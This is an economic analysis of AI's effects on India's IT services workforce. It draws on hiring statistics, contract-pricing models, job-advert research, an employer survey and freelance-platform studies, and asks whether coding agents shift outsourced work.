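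India's technology workforce grew by 2.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, while revenue grew by 6.1 per cent, according to Nasscom, the industry's trade association, in Jacob (2026), *AI Dampens Tech Hiring In India, 2.3% Growth in FY26 vs FY25*. Multibagg, an investment website, cites Nasscom data showing that the workforce grew by 135,000 people to 5.9 million, with most of the growth at captive centres. The five big contractors, which employ about a quarter of the workforce, shrank over the same year.

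Captive centres accounted for about 27 per cent of demand for IT workers in India in 2025, up from about 15 per cent a year earlier, according to Outsource Accelerator. Angel One's *India's Tech Hiring Drops 24% at Start of 2026* reports a lower share from Xpheno, 16 per cent of openings in January 2026. Xpheno found that openings at captive centres had risen by 7 per cent in a year, to about 17,000, while total openings had fallen by 24 per cent. This implies that captive centres added about 1,100 openings and other employers lost about 35,000. The shift to captive centres therefore can't explain most of the fall in openings, though it explains much of the growth in employment.

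Technology jobs are also spreading to Indian banks, manufacturers and hospitals. The job site foundit reported in August 2026 that demand for people in IT occupations had risen 10 per cent in a year, while hiring by the IT industry had fallen 6 per cent (Prokerala, *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually*, 2026). Not all of these jobs are offshored, because a programmer at an Indian bank usually serves Indian customers.

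Multinationals have also cut jobs at their captive centres, the offices they own in India. Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) counts more than 18,000 technology jobs cut in India during the year, including some at these centres. The total is about 0.3 per cent of the country's technology workforce.

### How AI changes the contract

Indian contractors traditionally charged by the hour for their staff, so they earned more by assigning more people to a project. By August 2026 the largest ones were increasingly tying their fees to results because clients were demanding steep price cuts, according to a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, describes this change in *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) as a move from selling "effort" to selling "outcomes".

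A contractor might have 100 programmers on a project, each working 160 hours a month. It charges the client $30 an hour, and its costs are $24 an hour. If AI makes the programmers 30 per cent more productive, 77 of them can do the same work.

| | Client pays per month | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $480,000 | $96,000 |
| With AI, paid by the hour | $369,000 | $74,000 |
| With AI, fixed price for the result | $480,000 | $185,000 |
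| With AI, fixed price cut by 25 per cent | $360,000 | $65,000 |

At a fixed price, the contractor's profit nearly doubles, and the contractor is still better off than before AI if it gives a discount of less than about 18 per cent.

The big five seem to have kept enough of the savings to protect their profits. In July to September 2026, TCS held its operating margin at 24 per cent and Infosys held its at 21 per cent, while the other three raised theirs. Crisil expects this protection to weaken from 2027, as the benefit of a weaker rupee fades and the firms spend more on AI.

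### When a more productive team shrinks

Whether the contractor still needs all 100 programmers depends on how much more work clients order when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the client gets the whole saving, the price of a given piece of work falls by 23 per cent and the number of programmers becomes

N = 100 × 1.3^(ε − 1)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the contractor keeps half of the saving, so that the price falls by only 11.5 per cent.

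| ε | Programmers if the client gets the whole saving | Programmers if the client gets half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 114 | 92 |
| 2 | 130 | 98 |

When ε is 1, the client spends the same amount and gets 30 per cent more software. Employment then stays the same, and it rises only if the client spends more in total. A contractor that keeps part of the saving is more profitable but employs fewer people, because clients have less reason to order more. The example assumes that AI is free. If the contractor has to pay for it, prices fall less and orders grow less.

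Lower costs probably increase demand least for maintenance, since a company won't want a second payroll system just because the first is cheaper to maintain. They are likely to increase demand more for new software, because many firms have long lists of projects they couldn't afford. Hiring in India fits this pattern. Neeti Sharma, who runs TeamLease Digital, says firms are laying off more people than they replace in application maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16 per cent a year.

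Beginners seem to have fewer openings in much of the market, though not everywhere. Foundit reported that a quarter of entry-level IT jobs had disappeared in a year. But the research firm UnearthInsight found that graduates made up 60 to 65 per cent of the net increase in staff at the big five in April to September 2026, and Infosys still planned to hire 20,000 graduates during the year.

### What Indian job adverts show

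The most careful study of AI and hiring in India covers the years before ChatGPT. Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023), in *AI and services-led growth*, used adverts from 2010 to 2019 on India's largest jobs website, which carried about 60 per cent of the country's online vacancies. They had no record of which firms used AI, so they identified them from adverts that mentioned skills such as machine learning or image recognition, on the assumption that most firms at the time acquired AI by hiring people who could build it.

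A growing firm might advertise for AI specialists and for everyone else at once, which would make AI appear to increase hiring. The researchers therefore predicted each office's AI adoption from the jobs it advertised in 2010–12, which they scored with the AI version of Webb's patent-based measure instead of the robot version. Offices whose work resembled later AI patents did go on to hire more AI specialists.

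Other vacancies at those offices then grew more slowly. When the growth rate of AI vacancies was 1 per cent higher, growth in other vacancies between 2010–12 and 2017–19 was 3.6 percentage points lower, and growth in the pay they offered was 2.6 points lower. An office whose exposure was one standard deviation above average would have had about 7 points less growth in other vacancies over seven years than an average office, or about a point less a year.

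*AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, measures only whether an office adopted AI. A 1 per cent higher predicted chance of adoption lowered growth in other vacancies by 8.1 points and growth in median pay offers by 4 points. These figures are larger than those in the earlier version, but they are in different units, so they don't show that the effect grew.

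Managers and other skilled professionals lost the most, especially in work that involved forecasting, research or description. Pay offers fell mainly because offices advertised fewer well-paid jobs rather than offering less for the same job.

The AI in this study made predictions, such as which customers would repay a loan, and couldn't write a program or answer an email. Job adverts also don't show how many people a firm hired or dismissed. The effect appears within offices and firms but, in the 2024 version, not across whole districts, so workers may have found jobs with other employers nearby.

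The World Bank found that South Asian job listings for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest to replace fell 20 per cent after ChatGPT's release, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *White-collar job listings see 20% drop due to AI*. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) compares outsourcing occupations with others before and after November 2022. It finds that adverts for outsourcing jobs fell relative to the rest, yet India's exports of computer services surged.

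A large gain in productivity could explain why exports rose while job adverts fell. Over-hiring could also explain it, because firms took on more people than they needed during the pandemic and could then expand for a while without advertising. Comparing outsourcing with other occupations does not rule out the second explanation, since technology firms over-hired more than most.

### What employers reported

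*AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 651 Indian IT offices, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 with support from OpenAI. After adopting AI, 65 per cent of the offices had reduced hiring and 24 per cent had increased it. Entry-level employment fell at 55 per cent of the offices and rose at 35 per cent, while mid-level employment rose more often than it fell.

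Demand had grown most for the occupations that employers considered most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI complements skilled technical workers, but they acknowledge that companies may instead be applying AI first where demand is already growing fastest. However, their data also show that 38 per cent of the departments most affected by AI had produced more with a smaller team, while only 11 per cent had produced less with a larger one.

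The survey recorded the direction of each change but not its size, so an office that hired two fewer people counts the same as one that hired 2,000 fewer. The survey is therefore better evidence of slower hiring than of changes in total employment. Mishra and colleagues also cite a household survey in which employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24, but those figures end before coding agents became useful.

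### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Online freelancing gives a faster test of AI's effect, because clients can stop hiring as soon as software can do the job, without waiting for a contract to end or closing an office. Freelancers do much of this work for clients in other countries, who can often choose between a writer in Manila and a chatbot for the same task.

Demirci and colleagues compared job posts on a large platform before and after ChatGPT's release. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual jobs, and that posts for creating images fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. Teutloff and colleagues divided jobs into those where AI could replace the worker's skills and those where it made those skills more useful.

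| Type of work | Change in demand | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Software, websites and apps | −21% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Graphic design | −18% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Machine-learning programming | +24% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Building AI chatbots | Nearly tripled | Teutloff and colleagues |

Jobs lasting only a few weeks declined most. Even in the growing fields, demand fell for beginners, though it rose for experienced freelancers. A third study, by Yiu and colleagues, found that freelancers bid on fewer jobs and that some left the platform.

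These studies come closer than most to testing whether software and foreign workers are substitutes in the price sense. ChatGPT cut the price of a passable product description almost to zero, and clients then bought less writing from freelancers, so for writing the two look like substitutes. Machine-learning programmers gained because cheaper and better AI made more firms want systems built around it.

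The effect on programming is less clear. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) tracked job posts, bids and completed jobs on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. It found that ChatGPT reduced demand in the affected fields but that programmers also used it to take on unfamiliar kinds of programming. For example, a freelancer in Bangalore who knew only one programming language could now bid for work in another.

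The data in these studies end in 2023, when technology companies were cutting their budgets. Comparing different kinds of work accounts for a general slump, but not for one that hit software harder than manual tasks. The effect on large contracts could also be quite different in size, because a bank can't replace the team that runs its payment system as easily as a shop can replace someone who writes product descriptions.

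### Do coding agents bring the work home?

When an agent turns instructions into code, writing the instructions becomes a larger part of the job, and someone who sits near the client can do this more easily. Agents also narrow the relative cost gap. If a programmer costs $90 an hour at home and $30 abroad, the one at home is three times as expensive. If each also uses $30 of computing an hour, the costs are $120 and $60, and the ratio falls to two. Doing the work at home would then cost the same as sending it abroad if distance doubled the hours it took, whereas before the hours would have had to triple.

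Executives at contractors told Reuters that they had lost entire projects because clients were using AI to do the work in-house. Some of that work may still be done abroad, since a client's own office can be in Hyderabad as well as in Ohio. The executives' accounts do not show how much work left or where it went.

US employment figures show no sign that offshored IT work is returning. Kumar reports in *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* that US information technology employment fell by 120,000 in the year to September 2026, to 2.74 million. The figure is only a rough guide to IT employment because it probably covers the government's "information" sector, which includes publishers and film studios but leaves out programmers who work for banks. Work could still be returning without adding jobs if AI agents do it under the supervision of the client's existing staff.

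TCS has been using more subcontractors, and Business Standard reports that tougher visa rules have pushed Indian firms to hire more people locally in the United States. This hiring creates work for Americans, but the cause is immigration policy rather than AI.

The opposing view is that agents make offshore teams more valuable. A programmer in Bangalore still earns less than one in Boston but can use the same agents, and can now take on larger projects or write to clients in clearer English. The growth of India's computer-service exports and captive centres supports this view, as does demand for AI skills. AI-related job listings in Indian IT rose by 16 per cent while listings overall fell, according to TechRepublic's *AI Jobs Rise 16% in India's IT Sector as Overall Listings Fall*.

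The evidence so far favours the second view on where the work is done. Foreign companies are still expanding their own offices in India, which they would have little reason to do if agents had made distance a much greater disadvantage. But agents may not increase the number of offshore jobs. If a company can get the same software from 77 people in Hyderabad instead of 100, it may keep all of the work there and still cut 23 jobs.
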